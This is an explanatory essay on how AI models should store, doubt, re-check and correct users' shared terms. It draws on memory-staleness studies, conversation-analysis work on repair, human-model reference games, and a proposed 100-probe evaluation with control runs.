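An agent with outdated memories can do worse than one with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) tested simulated agents that chose how to carry out tasks while the method that worked changed without warning. When the correct method had fully reversed, an agent that kept all its old memories active succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory and 95% for an agent that withdrew memories after they stopped working. The agents followed fixed rules instead of using a language model, which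 isolates the effect of memory but gives little evidence of how well a model would recognise that Dana's phrase had changed.

Zhou and colleagues also work out when this happens. Let ξ be the chance that the assistant retrieves the old meaning, η the chance that it then follows it, and b the benefit it gets from memories that are still valid. Memory does more harm than good when:

ξ × η > b

If a search finds the old entry for "the boys" 90% of the time and the assistant follows it in 60% of those cases, it will use the old meaning 54% of the time. The rest of its memory would have to raise the assistant's success rate by more than 54 percentage points to make up for that.

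Their agent withdraws a memory when recent evidence goes against it, without waiting for its lifetime average to fall. It estimates a memory's reliability as (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2) and withdraws the memory if this falls below 0.3. After ten successes, that would take 25 failures, so a second rule withdraws a memory once its recent success rate falls below 0.34. If "recent" means the last three uses, two failures are enough.

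One clear statement from Dana should be enough to correct the assistant. The second rule is more useful for weak evidence, such as edited recipients. The experiment also shows why the assistant should start to doubt an old meaning before it has a new one. An agent that replaced a memory only after finding something that worked did no better than one that kept everything, at 21%.

### Keeping the old meaning out of sight

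Smaller models often fail to pick the later meaning when they are shown both the old and new ones with their dates. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when it was given the current fact and an unrelated one. When an outdated version of the fact replaced the unrelated one, it answered only 33 correctly, even though the current fact was still there and the prompt specified the order of the two versions. The newer Qwen3 fell from 100% to 88%.

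At least some of the "current" facts were false, such as one crediting *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd instead of Beaumarchais. A model's general knowledge would have biased it towards the old answer, which makes the test harder than most updates. "The boys" is difficult for the same reason, since the ordinary meaning of the phrase will always suggest Dana's sons.

Telling a model to use the most recent dated entry doesn't help much. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), that instruction raised correct answers from 63% to 65%, compared with 84% when the search returned only current facts. Even a plain explanation of the change can mislead a model. In *When Old Facts Return* (2026), accuracy was 95% when the model saw only the current value and 85% when it read that the value "was A; is now B".

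Keeping the history is still useful. *TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each change as a record of the old state, the new one, the reason and the date. It had the best overall score in every comparison the paper reports, including 64.7% on the longest histories, against 61.6% for the next best system. On questions about the user's latest preferences in those histories, it scored 69.2%, slightly below the best alternative at 70.5%. Its advantage came from other questions, such as what to suggest in a new situation.

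When Dana asks for an email to "the boys", the assistant should see only the current meaning. If she asks who the boys were in an email from last March, it needs the earlier meaning. Searching current and past meanings separately would serve both requests.

### Rewriting without asking

Dreaming, ChatGPT's background process, updates memories as time passes, so Dana doesn't have to. If she has a plan to meet the boys next Thursday, Dreaming can later change that entry to a record of a past meeting without asking her, so that she doesn't get an outdated reminder a month later.

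Models need help keeping track of time. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested what happens when a user returns to a chat after an appointment has passed. Agents that could look up the date still wrote about the appointment as upcoming in 73 of 124 comparisons. Supplying the date before they answered cut this to 32. Even with the date supplied, the mistake became more common after a longer gap, rising from 18 of 93 cases after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

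The assistant can check a calendar to see whether Thursday has passed, but only Dana can confirm whom she means by "the boys". The background process might find a new accountancy firm in her chats and rewrite the entry to match. This saves her a question if the change is right. If it is wrong, it replaces a meaning she confirmed with one she has never seen, and she may find out only when an email reaches the wrong people.

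Rewriting can also remove the clues that a meaning was temporary. "The boys are doing my books this year" suggests an arrangement that may end, but a summary could easily turn it into "the boys do Dana's books". *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examines this loss. In one version of its test, the model is told to preserve the speaker's tense, convert phrases such as "next week" into dates, and never introduce words like "currently". These instructions are sensible for any process that rewrites entries, but a designer should check that the model follows them.

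A safer background process would update dates on its own, but not the meanings of confirmed terms. If it found signs that a meaning had changed, it could mark the term as contested and lower the assistant's confidence in the stored meaning. The next time the phrase mattered, the assistant would state its assumption or ask Dana a question.

### How confidence falls with time

An assistant should also become less confident when it has no sign of a change, because some changes never come up in a chat. Suppose it is 95% confident about "the boys" when Dana last confirms the meaning, and there is a 3% chance each month that the meaning changes. After n months in which she doesn't use the phrase:

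confidence = 0.95 × 0.97ⁿ

After six months, the assistant's confidence is 0.95 × 0.833, or about 0.79. Under the earlier rule, it could assume the meaning for an email draft without saying so if its confidence was above 0.83, so it should now state its assumption. Its confidence falls below 0.83 between the fourth and fifth months.

| Months since last confirmed | Confidence | Email draft | Shared folder | Tax file |
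|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | Assume | State | Ask |
| 3 | 0.87 | Assume | Ask | Ask |
| 6 | 0.79 | State | Ask | Ask |
| 12 | 0.66 | State | Ask | Ask |

The 3% rate is only an example, and the right rate depends on the term. If Dana has changed accountants twice in ten years, the rate for "the boys" is nearer 1.7% a month. If she has replaced her short deck three times in two years, the rate for that term is 12.5% a month, and confidence would fall from 0.95 to 0.43 in six months. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) likewise argues that the type of fact can't determine how long a memory should last, because routines differ so much between users. If the assistant has little history from Dana, it can start from a typical rate for nicknames or files and adjust it as it sees how often hers change.

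The assistant shouldn't delete the entry just because the figure is low. Even at 0.66, the accountants are the most likely reading, and Dana would be annoyed to have to explain them from scratch. The clock should restart only when she shows what she means, not when the assistant uses the entry again.

A single piece of news can lower the assistant's confidence in a stored meaning more than months of elapsed time. If Dana mentions a new accountancy firm, the assistant might put the chance that the meaning of "the boys" has changed at 60%. Its confidence in the stored meaning would then drop from 0.95 to 0.38 in a day, a fall that would take about 30 months at the ordinary rate.

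### When to check again

**A fixed schedule** is simple, but most of its questions are about terms that haven't changed or that nobody is about to use. If Dana has 40 stored terms and the assistant asks about each one every three months, she will spend 80 minutes a year answering, at half a minute per question.

Asking quarterly doesn't even remove the need to ask before a serious action. The tax file requires confidence above 0.992. Even if Dana's confirmation made the assistant completely certain, a 3% monthly chance of change would bring its confidence below that level in about eight days, so the last quarterly confirmation would hardly ever be recent enough.

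Scheduled checks suit tasks that run without the user's involvement. If an assistant sends copies of a user's invoices to "the boys" on the first of every month, she may never write anything that would reveal a change in who "the boys" are. A monthly notice listing the recipients would give her a regular chance to spot one.

**A triggering event**, such as a new firm or a returned email, helps the assistant ask about a term whose meaning may really have changed. These events are hard to recognise because models often miss what a change implies. TRACE first searches widely for earlier statements that a new message might affect, then checks the original messages to see whether the old statement can still be true. For example, a confirmed change of destination may cancel a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains doesn't.

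For Dana, the first step could link "the boys" to every message about accountants, invoices or tax. The second would discard "the accountants were slow this month" and keep "I've moved to a new firm". It helps if the entry records what the meaning depends on, which in this case is that the two men still do her accounts. Since both steps rely on a model's judgement, the assistant will still miss some changes.

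When the assistant finds a likely change, it can lower its confidence in the stored meaning and wait to ask until the user next uses the phrase. Dana may have mentioned the new firm while asking for help with a book cover, and a question then about her nickname for the old accountants would only interrupt her. When she next uses the nickname, the assistant might ask, "Should this go to your new firm or to the two accountants you used before?"

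**Waiting to ask until the next high-stakes use** avoids questions about terms the user never uses again, and it works even when the assistant has missed the event that changed a term's meaning. The assistant asks who should receive the tax file each time before sending it, even if the user confirmed the recipient eight days ago. If she sends three such files a year, the questions take her a minute and a half in total.

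The assistant has to recognise when misreading a phrase would matter, and misreadings that are minor individually can be serious together. For example, Dana may have stopped using "the boys" to mean her accountants without the assistant noticing, so it still records payments for "the boys" as accountancy fees. No single payment may justify a question, but the year's accounts combine them all, so the assistant should show Dana whom it took the phrase to mean before she files the accounts.

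Most terms need only the last two methods. Events lower the assistant's confidence in a stored meaning between uses, and the stakes of the next task determine whether it has to ask. Scheduled checks are worth adding for standing instructions, like the monthly invoices, that Dana would otherwise have no reason to review.

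## Correcting a misreading and the record behind it

Before filing her accounts, Dana finds the £300 for her sons' school trip listed under accountancy fees. "No, that was for my sons," she writes. The assistant can quickly recategorise the payment, but it also has to work out whether its record of "the boys" needs changing and whether it made the same mistake elsewhere.

### Who starts a repair and who completes it

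In 1977, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, pointed out that one person can start a repair and another can complete it. When the problem is in something Dana wrote, there are four possibilities:

| | Dana completes the repair | The assistant completes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana starts it** | She writes "email the boys, I mean the accountants" | She writes "email the boys at, what's the firm called?" and the assistant supplies the name |
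| **The assistant starts it** | It asks "Your accountants or your sons?" and she answers | She writes "the 21-page deck" and it asks "You mean the 12-page one?" |

In a study of recorded conversations, people mostly corrected their own words. Listeners usually waited for the speaker to finish, often left a short gap, and then pointed out the problem without correcting it. When one man called a waitress a waiter, his friend asked "Wait-er?" and let him find the right word.

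Listeners rarely corrected the speaker, and when they did, they often softened the correction by phrasing it as a question, such as "You mean narrow?" Schegloff and colleagues explain that someone who understands a remark well enough to correct it can usually just reply to it. Likewise, if Dana types "the short dekc", the assistant should open the file without mentioning the spelling.

### When a reply reveals the misreading

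Suppose Dana writes "remind the boys about Thursday", the assistant drafts a message to her sons, and she replies "no, I meant the accountants". She is repairing her own message after seeing how the assistant understood it. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls this third position repair because it comes third, after the original message and the reply that revealed the problem.

In his example from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. The engineer began pointing out shelters. When she told him she meant the roads, he said "Oh!", checked that she wanted the closed ones, and started again.

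Such repairs can have four parts, nearly always in this order: a "no", an acceptance of any apology or excuse, a rejection of the wrong reading ("I don't mean the shelters"), and the repair itself ("I mean the roads"). Any part can be missing. Schegloff argues that the "no" signals a repair more than a disagreement. The repair gives the listener another chance to respond to the original message, so the assistant should answer Dana's first request again instead of defending its reply.

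The repair can come much later than the third message. On a radio phone-in, a teenage caller said that suburban children don't usually rob for the sake of the object. He didn't explain that he meant school vandalism until the host mentioned a child robbing a store, more than a page of transcript later. Similarly, Dana's correction about the £300 came late because she had not looked at the budget category before.

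People can make this kind of repair only if they can see what the other person misunderstood. Another caller had lost his driving licence and worked at a driving school. The host took him for an instructor and asked what he did at school. The caller didn't realise what the host was assuming, so he could only say "Excuse me?", and repeating the question didn't help. If Dana responds to a reply with "what?", the assistant should reconsider how it read her earlier message before repeating itself.

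Sometimes the listener discovers the mistake first. An official phoned a truck yard manager called Phil and reached his son, also called Phil. When the official asked about dispatching trucks, the son said "Oh you want my daddy." Schegloff found only a handful of these cases, but an assistant could also catch its own misreading this way. If Dana had followed her message about the £300 with "will that cover the coach?", the assistant could have replied, "That sounds like a school trip. I'd put the money under accountancy fees, but I've now moved it to family spending."

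Speakers also let misreadings pass. One woman asked her sister whether the sister's husband had missed his golf, and the sister answered about herself. The woman sympathised, then asked about him again as though for the first time. Schegloff notes that someone who lets a misreading pass can seem to have endorsed it. An assistant with persistent memory can then record the misreading as something the user endorsed.

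### Corrections without a "no"

*On exposed and embedded correction in conversation* (Jefferson, 1987) distinguishes exposed correction, where people stop to deal with the mistake, from embedded correction, where they use the right word in their next turn and carry on. "No, that was for my sons" is an exposed correction. If Dana had replied to "I've put £300 towards accountancy fees" with "Great, add £20 to the school trip money for lunches," her correction would have been embedded.

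An assistant could easily miss this correction, because the message begins with approval and contains a new task. It might create a £20 entry for the trip and leave the £300 where it was. Dana gives a clue by mentioning school trip money as though it were already in the budget, when the budget has none. If she had only written "the accountants' money" instead of "accountancy fees", she would not have been correcting anything.

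The assistant can reply just as lightly, but it should say what it changed: "The school trip now has £320, including the £300 I'd put under accountancy." If it used her words but left the money under accountancy, it would hide the mistake again.

Approval is also weak evidence that the assistant was right. Jefferson's *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction* describes listeners who could have spotted an error but just acknowledged the statement. When the speaker then corrected it, they gave the same response again. Dana might likewise write "thanks" after both the wrong budget and the right one.

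A correction can also come when nobody expects a new reply. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* examines a rare case in which a speaker explained a problem after the exchange containing it seemed to be over. If Dana mentions weeks later that the £300 was for a school trip, the assistant should correct the accounts even if she isn't asking for anything.

### How often repair fails

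Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, studied repair in old chat logs where people helped each other with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. These conversations resemble work with an assistant because strangers typed to each other to get something done. In 61% of 200 conversations, annotators found at least one place where the two people's assumptions had diverged and disrupted the exchange.

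In a subset of 70 conversations, the researchers also recorded whether anyone addressed each explicit request for repair:

| Outcome of the conversation | Requests for repair | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 33 | 27% |
| Some progress | 42 | 19% |
| No progress | 36 | 31% |

People who made no progress left the most requests unanswered, but those who solved the problem left more unanswered than those who made only some progress. With just 8 to 11 unanswered requests in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the figures show that even people trying to help often overlook a request for repair.

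Sarkar and colleagues then asked language models to find the same disruptions. GPT-4o scored about 51% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and about 22% when it also had to mark the right stretch of conversation. The annotators often disagreed with one another too. Their agreement scores were 44% to 66% on the first measure and 14% to 26% on the second.

The model was more likely to miss disruptions that came later in a conversation or had no explicit request for repair. In one case it missed, a helper recommended a program called nmap, and the other person asked "how about nmap?" The helper took this as a suggestion and replied "yeah, i said nmap". The person then explained, in a third position repair phrased as a question, that they wanted to know how to use it.

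Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, and spotting a misunderstanding between two other people is a different task from responding to a user. Designers should still include corrections that don't contain the word "no" when they test whether an assistant recognises repair.

### From the correction to the earlier work

Once the assistant recognises a correction, it should take five steps in order.

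**A brief acknowledgement is enough.** The assistant can say "Sorry, that was for your sons' school trip", which states the new reading so Dana can object if that is wrong too. A long apology would give her more to deal with. In one phone call Schegloff analysed, a man apologised for something a woman hadn't meant as a complaint, and she had to reassure him before explaining what she had meant.

**Redo the task.** The assistant moves the £300 to family spending and recalculates the totals without waiting for another request. A school trip isn't a business expense, so Dana's recorded profit rises by £300. If the mistake were an email sent to the wrong people, the assistant should tell her who received it, draft the correct message and offer to write to the people who got it by mistake.

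**Decide how far the correction reaches.** Dana may be correcting one message, one kind of message or the whole meaning:

| What Dana writes | How far it reaches | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| "No, that £300 was for my sons" | This message | Keep the meaning and record the mistake |
| "If it's about school, the boys are always my sons" | Messages about school | Add the exception |
| "I don't call the accountants that any more" | From now on | Retire the old meaning |

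If Dana's wording doesn't make clear how broadly her correction applies, the assistant should make the smallest change to its record that would explain the mistake. Dana may then have to correct it again, but too broad a change could lead the assistant to send her next invoice to her sons. If she makes a similar correction twice, the assistant can ask, "Should I always take 'the boys' to mean your sons when you mention school?"

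The assistant should add Dana's correction to the entry in her own words, with the date, and stop counting the £300 message as evidence that she means the accountants. Suppose it had counted four such uses in messages about work, including this one, for an estimate of 0.84 with the weak prior. If it counts the £300 message as one about work in which she meant her sons, the estimate falls to (0.2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.64. If it counts the message as one about home instead, the estimate for work is (0.2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.80. Both are below the 0.83 needed to assume the meaning for an email draft, so the assistant should state its reading until it has more evidence.

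**The assistant should check earlier work that used the wrong reading.** It can search the accounts for other payments that Dana described as being for "the boys" and compare them with the accountants' invoices. If it finds a £50 payment from January with no invoice, it should ask about it, because the accountants may not have sent one. It should also look for any work it based on the wrong total, such as an estimate of her tax bill. These checks are much easier if the assistant records which memory entry it used for each piece of work.

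### Why a corrected meaning can return

Grush warns that an assistant may keep an old instruction alongside the new one meant to replace it. For example, if someone changes the rules for how an assistant edits their writing, it may switch between the old and new rules. Old material can also turn up in the wrong place. While Grush was planning a piece of fiction, Gemini brought up a country from an unrelated story.

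Like a deletion, a correction is incomplete if it changes only the saved entry. A summary could still mention £300 for Dana's accountants, and a background process could reread the March chat, where the assistant made the mistake, and save the wrong meaning again.

Companies' controls don't always let users check for this. According to Grush, ChatGPT users can ask it to forget something, delete individual memories in the personalisation settings or clear them all. But ChatGPT's summary page is incomplete, so the old meaning may remain even if Dana no longer sees it there. In Claude, correcting a saved topic may not stop a search from finding the old chat. Grush found that Gemini had largely replaced its simple list of memories with an activity log, although users can now edit its summary.

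Clearing everything would probably remove the mistake, but Dana would also lose the terms that work. It would be better for one correction to cover every place where the assistant might find the old meaning. The assistant can rewrite the entry and the summary, but it should leave the March chat unchanged, because it is the record of what each of them wrote. The assistant can attach the correction to the chat so that a search returns both.

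The assistant should also keep a short record of what it has ruled out, such as "The £300 in March was not for the accountants. Dana corrected this on 14 April." If it only deleted the mistake, a background process that found the March chat would have no record that the reading was wrong. If Dana wants the assistant to forget the subject, it should delete this record along with the other copies.

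### When Dana and the record disagree

Dana may also dispute what she and the assistant agreed on. The entry for "the short deck" defines it as the 12-page portfolio, but she writes, "No, we said it was the one without the children's illustrations."

The assistant should first check whether Dana is thinking of a different file. In another of Schegloff's phone-in calls, the host and a caller ended up almost shouting about whether American troops were "there" under the United Nations, because the host meant Vietnam and the caller meant Korea. They discovered the misunderstanding and made peace only after the caller came back with a page reference from an almanac. More evidence for either side's claim would not have helped until they knew which country the other meant.

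If they do mean the same file, the assistant should record both its earlier description (the 12-page version) and Dana's correction (the version without the children's illustrations), with their dates. It can then reply, "My note from June has it as the 12-page version. I'll use your meaning from now on." It shouldn't pretend to remember an agreement it has no record of. It also has no reason to argue for the old meaning, because the note may have been an inference and "the short deck" is Dana's own term.

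Users may object if an assistant insists on its own version. Ueno cites a 2025 study by Habibi and colleagues in which people worked out the meanings of symbols with conversational AI. When the system defined a meaning on its own, people might accept it, adopt part of it or resist it, and some might feel controlled. The study did not test disputes about stored memories, but Dana could react similarly if the assistant quoted June's entry to prove her wrong.

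The old record still matters if other people relied on it. If Dana promised a publisher "the short deck" in June and attached the 12-page file, her later correction of what the phrase means doesn't change what the publisher received. The assistant should use the corrected meaning for new work and tell her which file she sent.

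## Testing whether an assistant shares a meaning or only stores it

After Dana's correction, the assistant's entry for "the short deck" matches what she means by it, so the assistant has stored her meaning. Whether they share it depends on what happens when one of them next uses the phrase, which a designer can learn only by testing the two together. Researchers have run similar tests using reference games in which a model replaces one or both partners.

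### Models as partners

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, ran a tangram game with GPT-5. Each pair described the same ten figures five times, taking turns as director, and after every guess both partners saw the right answer. People did not know whether their partner was a person or a model.

| Pair | Accuracy, start to end | Words per description, start to end |
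|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end |

The two copies of GPT-5 became almost perfectly accurate without learning to say less. The mixed pairs still got about three in ten figures wrong in the last round.

One likely reason is that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. When two people played, 68% of their descriptions used only a comparison to something familiar, such as an ice skater. When two models played, 5% did, and the rest relied at least partly on shapes and angles. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the model did not use. Directors generally reused more of a description if it had worked last time, but GPT-5 showed no clear sign of doing this when its partner was a person.

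In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Mixed pairs' descriptions were then about as long as those of human pairs. The mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but were still much less accurate than human pairs. With the new style, 59% of the model's partners thought it was a person, up from 12%.

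A tangram game tests vision as well as language, so these error rates don't predict how often an assistant would misread "the boys". But the same model did very well with a copy of itself and badly with people, so an assistant that scores well on benchmarks with simulated users, such as MemPABench and Memora, may not do as well with Dana.

Model pairs did worse in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026). One partner, the director, described photographs of 12 baskets for the other to match, and the roles stayed the same for all four rounds. When both partners were GPT-5.2, accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it added new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some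 people asked it clarifying questions at first and then seemed to give up.

Researchers from both teams then looked for the cause of the disagreement. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play the basket game under two kinds of prompt. GPT-5.5 used an average of 710 words a round when instructed to be informative but concise, and about three quarters fewer when explicitly instructed to keep shortening its descriptions. By the fifth round under the explicit instructions, it described all 12 baskets in only 33 words, with labels such as "bunny red eye", and its accuracy was 97.5%.

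An assistant can use a short, stable label because it was instructed to. If a company's prompt tells the assistant to use customers' own names for things, it may write "I've emailed the boys" only because it is following the prompt.

Accuracy was high under both prompts in the June game. Models kept the earlier conversation and pictures, whereas in the January game they kept only the conversation. The pictures may have helped them connect each description to the right basket, but the researchers had also corrected their code, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement. Still, an assistant that remembers the phrase "the short deck" without a link to the file may likewise struggle to identify the right file.

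### Shared history or shared habits

Two copies of a model may use the same words because they have talked to each other or because both would have used those words anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations with a control made from spliced conversations.

One test used real games between copies of GPT-5 and real games between people. It matched a round from one pair's game with a round from another pair's game that was about the same figure, came at a similar point and had a similar number of turns. It then spliced the two rounds together as though the speakers had been partners. Both speakers in a spliced pair had described the figure before, but not to each other. If a pair's shared words come from its own history, splicing should remove most of them.

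People's shared vocabulary depended on having talked to each other. About one turn in five in a real human conversation contained an expression from the pair's shared vocabulary, and the odds of finding one were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in spliced ones. For GPT-5, the share of such turns was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in spliced pairs, so the models' agreement on words did not depend on their conversation.

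Jones and colleagues instead took their results as evidence that their model pairs were forming genuine conventions, because two copies of GPT-5 understood each other only 56% of the time at first. If shared training were enough, the copies should have done well from the start.

Both findings can be true. GPT-5 clearly learned something during Jones's game, but both partners saw the right answer after every turn, so each could have learned how to describe and recognise the figures in general. A more direct test, which neither experiment ran, would replace one partner halfway through with a copy that had played the same game with someone else. If accuracy hardly fell after the swap, the original pair had learned the task without forming a pact.

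The spliced control also has a weakness. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and two long descriptions of the same figure will nearly always share an expression. A measure so close to 100% can't detect a small effect of history. A second measure, of how much the partners reused expressions over time, did show a modest difference between real and spliced pairs. The model games also ended early, so each figure came up 1.7 times on average, versus 3.9 in the human games. The safest conclusion is that matching words alone are poor evidence of a shared meaning.

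Results from other models are mixed. *TRACE*, a tangram paper unrelated to the memory method of the same name, cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell. Human pairs in that study improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, formed no comparable conventions.

In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) tested eight more recent models as matchers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within about 7 percentage points of the human baseline, while GPT-5.5 was about 25 points below it. The baseline was demanding because it included only human games with high accuracy. The models did worst when they received no description and had to identify each picture by asking yes-or-no questions, even though they asked the most questions in that condition. They were also often overconfident, which matters for an assistant that uses its own confidence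 to decide whether to ask.

### Training a model to shorten its descriptions

Training can make models behave more like human partners. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used software to find repeated mentions of the same thing in 2,000 television scripts. They trained two small open models to prefer the characters' shorter later mentions over repeating the full first mention. They also trained the models to keep first mentions full, because a listener who has never heard the full description can't follow the short version.

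In a word game the models had not trained on, Gemma's messages became 26% shorter over six rounds, ending at 31 characters, and Llama's became 14% shorter, ending at 42. People's messages ended at 17 characters.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) needed no human conversations for this stage of training. A model wrote four descriptions of a picture, and a second model guessed which picture each one described. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that were longer or led to a wrong one.

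With human listeners, the trained model's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, and listeners chose the right photograph about 15% more often. By the fourth mention, listeners responded 52% faster to it than to a model that hadn't adapted.

Rewarding only success or only brevity did not work. A model trained only to succeed made its messages 7% longer over the game. When the researchers rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

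An assistant should focus on avoiding needless questions rather than shortening its messages, since a needless question takes far more of Dana's time than a few extra words. The trained model also had access to the whole game as it played, whereas an assistant has only what its memory kept from past months.

### How well models build their own memory

DyadMem, the benchmark by Tao and colleagues, tests whether an assistant remembers its working relationship with a user as well as facts about the user. Its entries include the role an assistant has taken on, procedures it has agreed with the user and rules it has learned from the user's feedback. An example of such a rule would be "When Dana mentions school, take 'the boys' to mean her sons."

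Models answered between 79% and 96% of the questions correctly when given the right memories. When they had to build, update and search their own memory, the average fell to 48% for models with downloadable weights and 57% for the others. The best model, Kimi K3, reached 75%. Deletion was one serious problem, as around four in five of the memories that models deleted should have been kept.

Final answers could hide these failures. On average, 10% to 14% of the answers marked correct had no support in the memories the model retrieved. A model's willingness to guess also affected its score. Qwen3-4B scored 44% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 38%, but the smaller model declined to answer 16% of the questions, compared with 43% for the larger one. When the researchers counted only correct answers that the retrieved memories supported, the larger model was slightly ahead.

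Every DyadMem question has an answer in the history, so declining to answer is always a mistake. But the meaning of a shared term is sometimes unclear from the history, and an assistant should then ask the user.

Li, Yao and Zheng's *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) included such cases. The models tested saw a possible memory and a later situation, then chose whether to save the memory permanently, use it only once, check an outside source or ask the user. A policy of always saving never missed a memory worth keeping, but it saved the wrong thing in 74% of the 70 main test cases.

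Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right choice in 81% of cases, but it chose to ask in only half of the 12 cases where it should have asked. When it had to carry out its choice by calling a tool, its accuracy fell to 53%. The two versions had different instructions, so the tool call may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a designer should test what an assistant does with a request instead of asking it what it would do.

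### A test with 100 probes

A probe is a request containing a term whose correct meaning the tester knows. This proposed test has 100, based on conversations from earlier weeks:

| Probes | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 40 stable terms | "The boys" are still Dana's accountants | Use the stored meaning |
| 30 changed terms | Dana has mentioned a new firm but hasn't said whether "the boys" now work there | Ask |
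| 20 terms never agreed | The assistant suggested "the long deck" and Dana ignored it; she now uses the phrase for another file | Ask |
| 10 terms belonging to someone else | Dana's husband uses her account and writes "the boys" | Ask |

The first 40 probes test whether the assistant can store a meaning and use it. The other 60 test whether it can tell when the user doesn't share the stored meaning. In all 60, the stored meaning must be wrong, and the history should not make the right one clear. If Dana has clearly explained a new meaning, the assistant should simply use it, so that case belongs in a separate set.

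The tasks should have similar stakes, high enough that a misreading matters but low enough that the assistant doesn't always need to ask the user. A tax file would be unsuitable because the assistant should ask about it regardless of what its record contains.

*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) tests whether a search returns the right memories. It uses several similar groups, including replaced terms, identical names in different projects and information from another user. The 100 probes also test what the assistant does after the search.

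A tester counts two kinds of mistake. Silent errors are the silent misreadings described earlier, and needless questions are those about a term whose stored meaning still holds. Four simple policies show why neither count is enough by itself:

| Policy | Silent errors (out of 60) | Needless questions (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume | 60 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0 | 40 |
| Ask half the time at random | 30 | 20 |
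| Always state the assumption, if users catch 60% of errors | 24 | 0 |

An assistant that always asks makes no silent errors, and one that always assumes asks no needless questions, so a tester who reported only one of these counts would rate one of these strategies as perfect. Combining the counts into one accuracy score is also misleading because the score depends on the mix of probes. Always assuming gets 40% right here, but it would get 80% right if 80% of the terms were stable.

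The last row shows why the tester has to count wrong readings that the assistant stated but real users missed. Otherwise, an assistant could get a perfect result by adding "(your accountants)" to everything.

How often an assistant asks questions is also a poor guide to how well it judges when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask better questions, compares several methods on complete and incomplete instructions. Agents using some of these methods asked about incomplete instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in how well they judged when a question was necessary.

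Suppose two assistants take the test. The cautious one makes 9 silent errors and asks 6 needless questions, and the bold one makes 18 silent errors and asks 2 needless ones. The cautious assistant makes fewer mistakes in total, 15 compared with 20, but it isn't the better choice for every task.

In ordinary use, stable terms will be much more common than in the test. If the stored meaning holds in 95 of every 100 uses and a question takes half a minute, the average time lost per 100 uses, including the time for necessary questions, is:

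| Loss from one silent error | Cautious assistant | Bold assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (an email draft) | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 8 minutes (a shared folder) | 15 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 60 minutes (a file nobody can recall) | 54 minutes | 94 minutes |

Dana would lose less time if she used the bold assistant for drafts and the cautious one for files she can't take back. A designer would need both rates to work this out.

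The counts are small, so the tester should report the uncertainty in each error rate. Nine silent errors in 60 is a rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 26%. With only ten probes about other people's terms, an assistant that makes no errors could still have a true error rate of up to 28%. Running the test with many users would narrow these ranges and show whether the results depend on one person's way of talking.

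### Delays and control runs

The test should use real delays. A reference game takes a single session, and all of it usually fits in the model's context. The tester should introduce each term in an ordinary conversation, let the user carry on with other work, and run the probe weeks later, after the background process has summarised and rewritten the memory. Li and colleagues set some of their cases 30 days later, but they only told the model about the delay, so no memory had time to change.

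Testing some stable terms after a day, others after four weeks and others after twelve would help show why an assistant fails. If it fails after a day, it may never have understood the term or saved it properly. If it passes the one-day tests but fails the twelve-week ones, it has probably lost the meanings or can no longer find them.

A probe can also change the memory. If Dana answers a question about "the boys", the assistant may update its entry, making the next probe easier. The tester can avoid this by saving a copy of the account before the first probe and restoring it after each one.

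**The empty-memory control** repeats the same 100 requests in an account with no stored memories. A request such as "Send the March accounts to the boys for the tax return" strongly hints at who "the boys" are, so the assistant could answer correctly without remembering anything. If it handles 36 of the 40 stable terms correctly with memory and 15 without, memory accounts for a gain of 21.

The control can also show when memory does harm. If the assistant makes 24 silent errors on the other 60 probes with memory and 10 without, memory has added 14. In an average over all 100 probes, the gain on stable terms would partly offset these added errors.

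**A swapped-memory control** uses the same idea as the spliced conversations. The tester gives the assistant another illustrator's memory, in which "the boys" are two printers, and repeats Dana's request. If the assistant still chooses Dana's accountants, it probably worked out the answer from the message or her address book. If it chooses the printers, it is following the memory entry. That may be right for a stable term, but it also shows how much damage a wrong entry could do.

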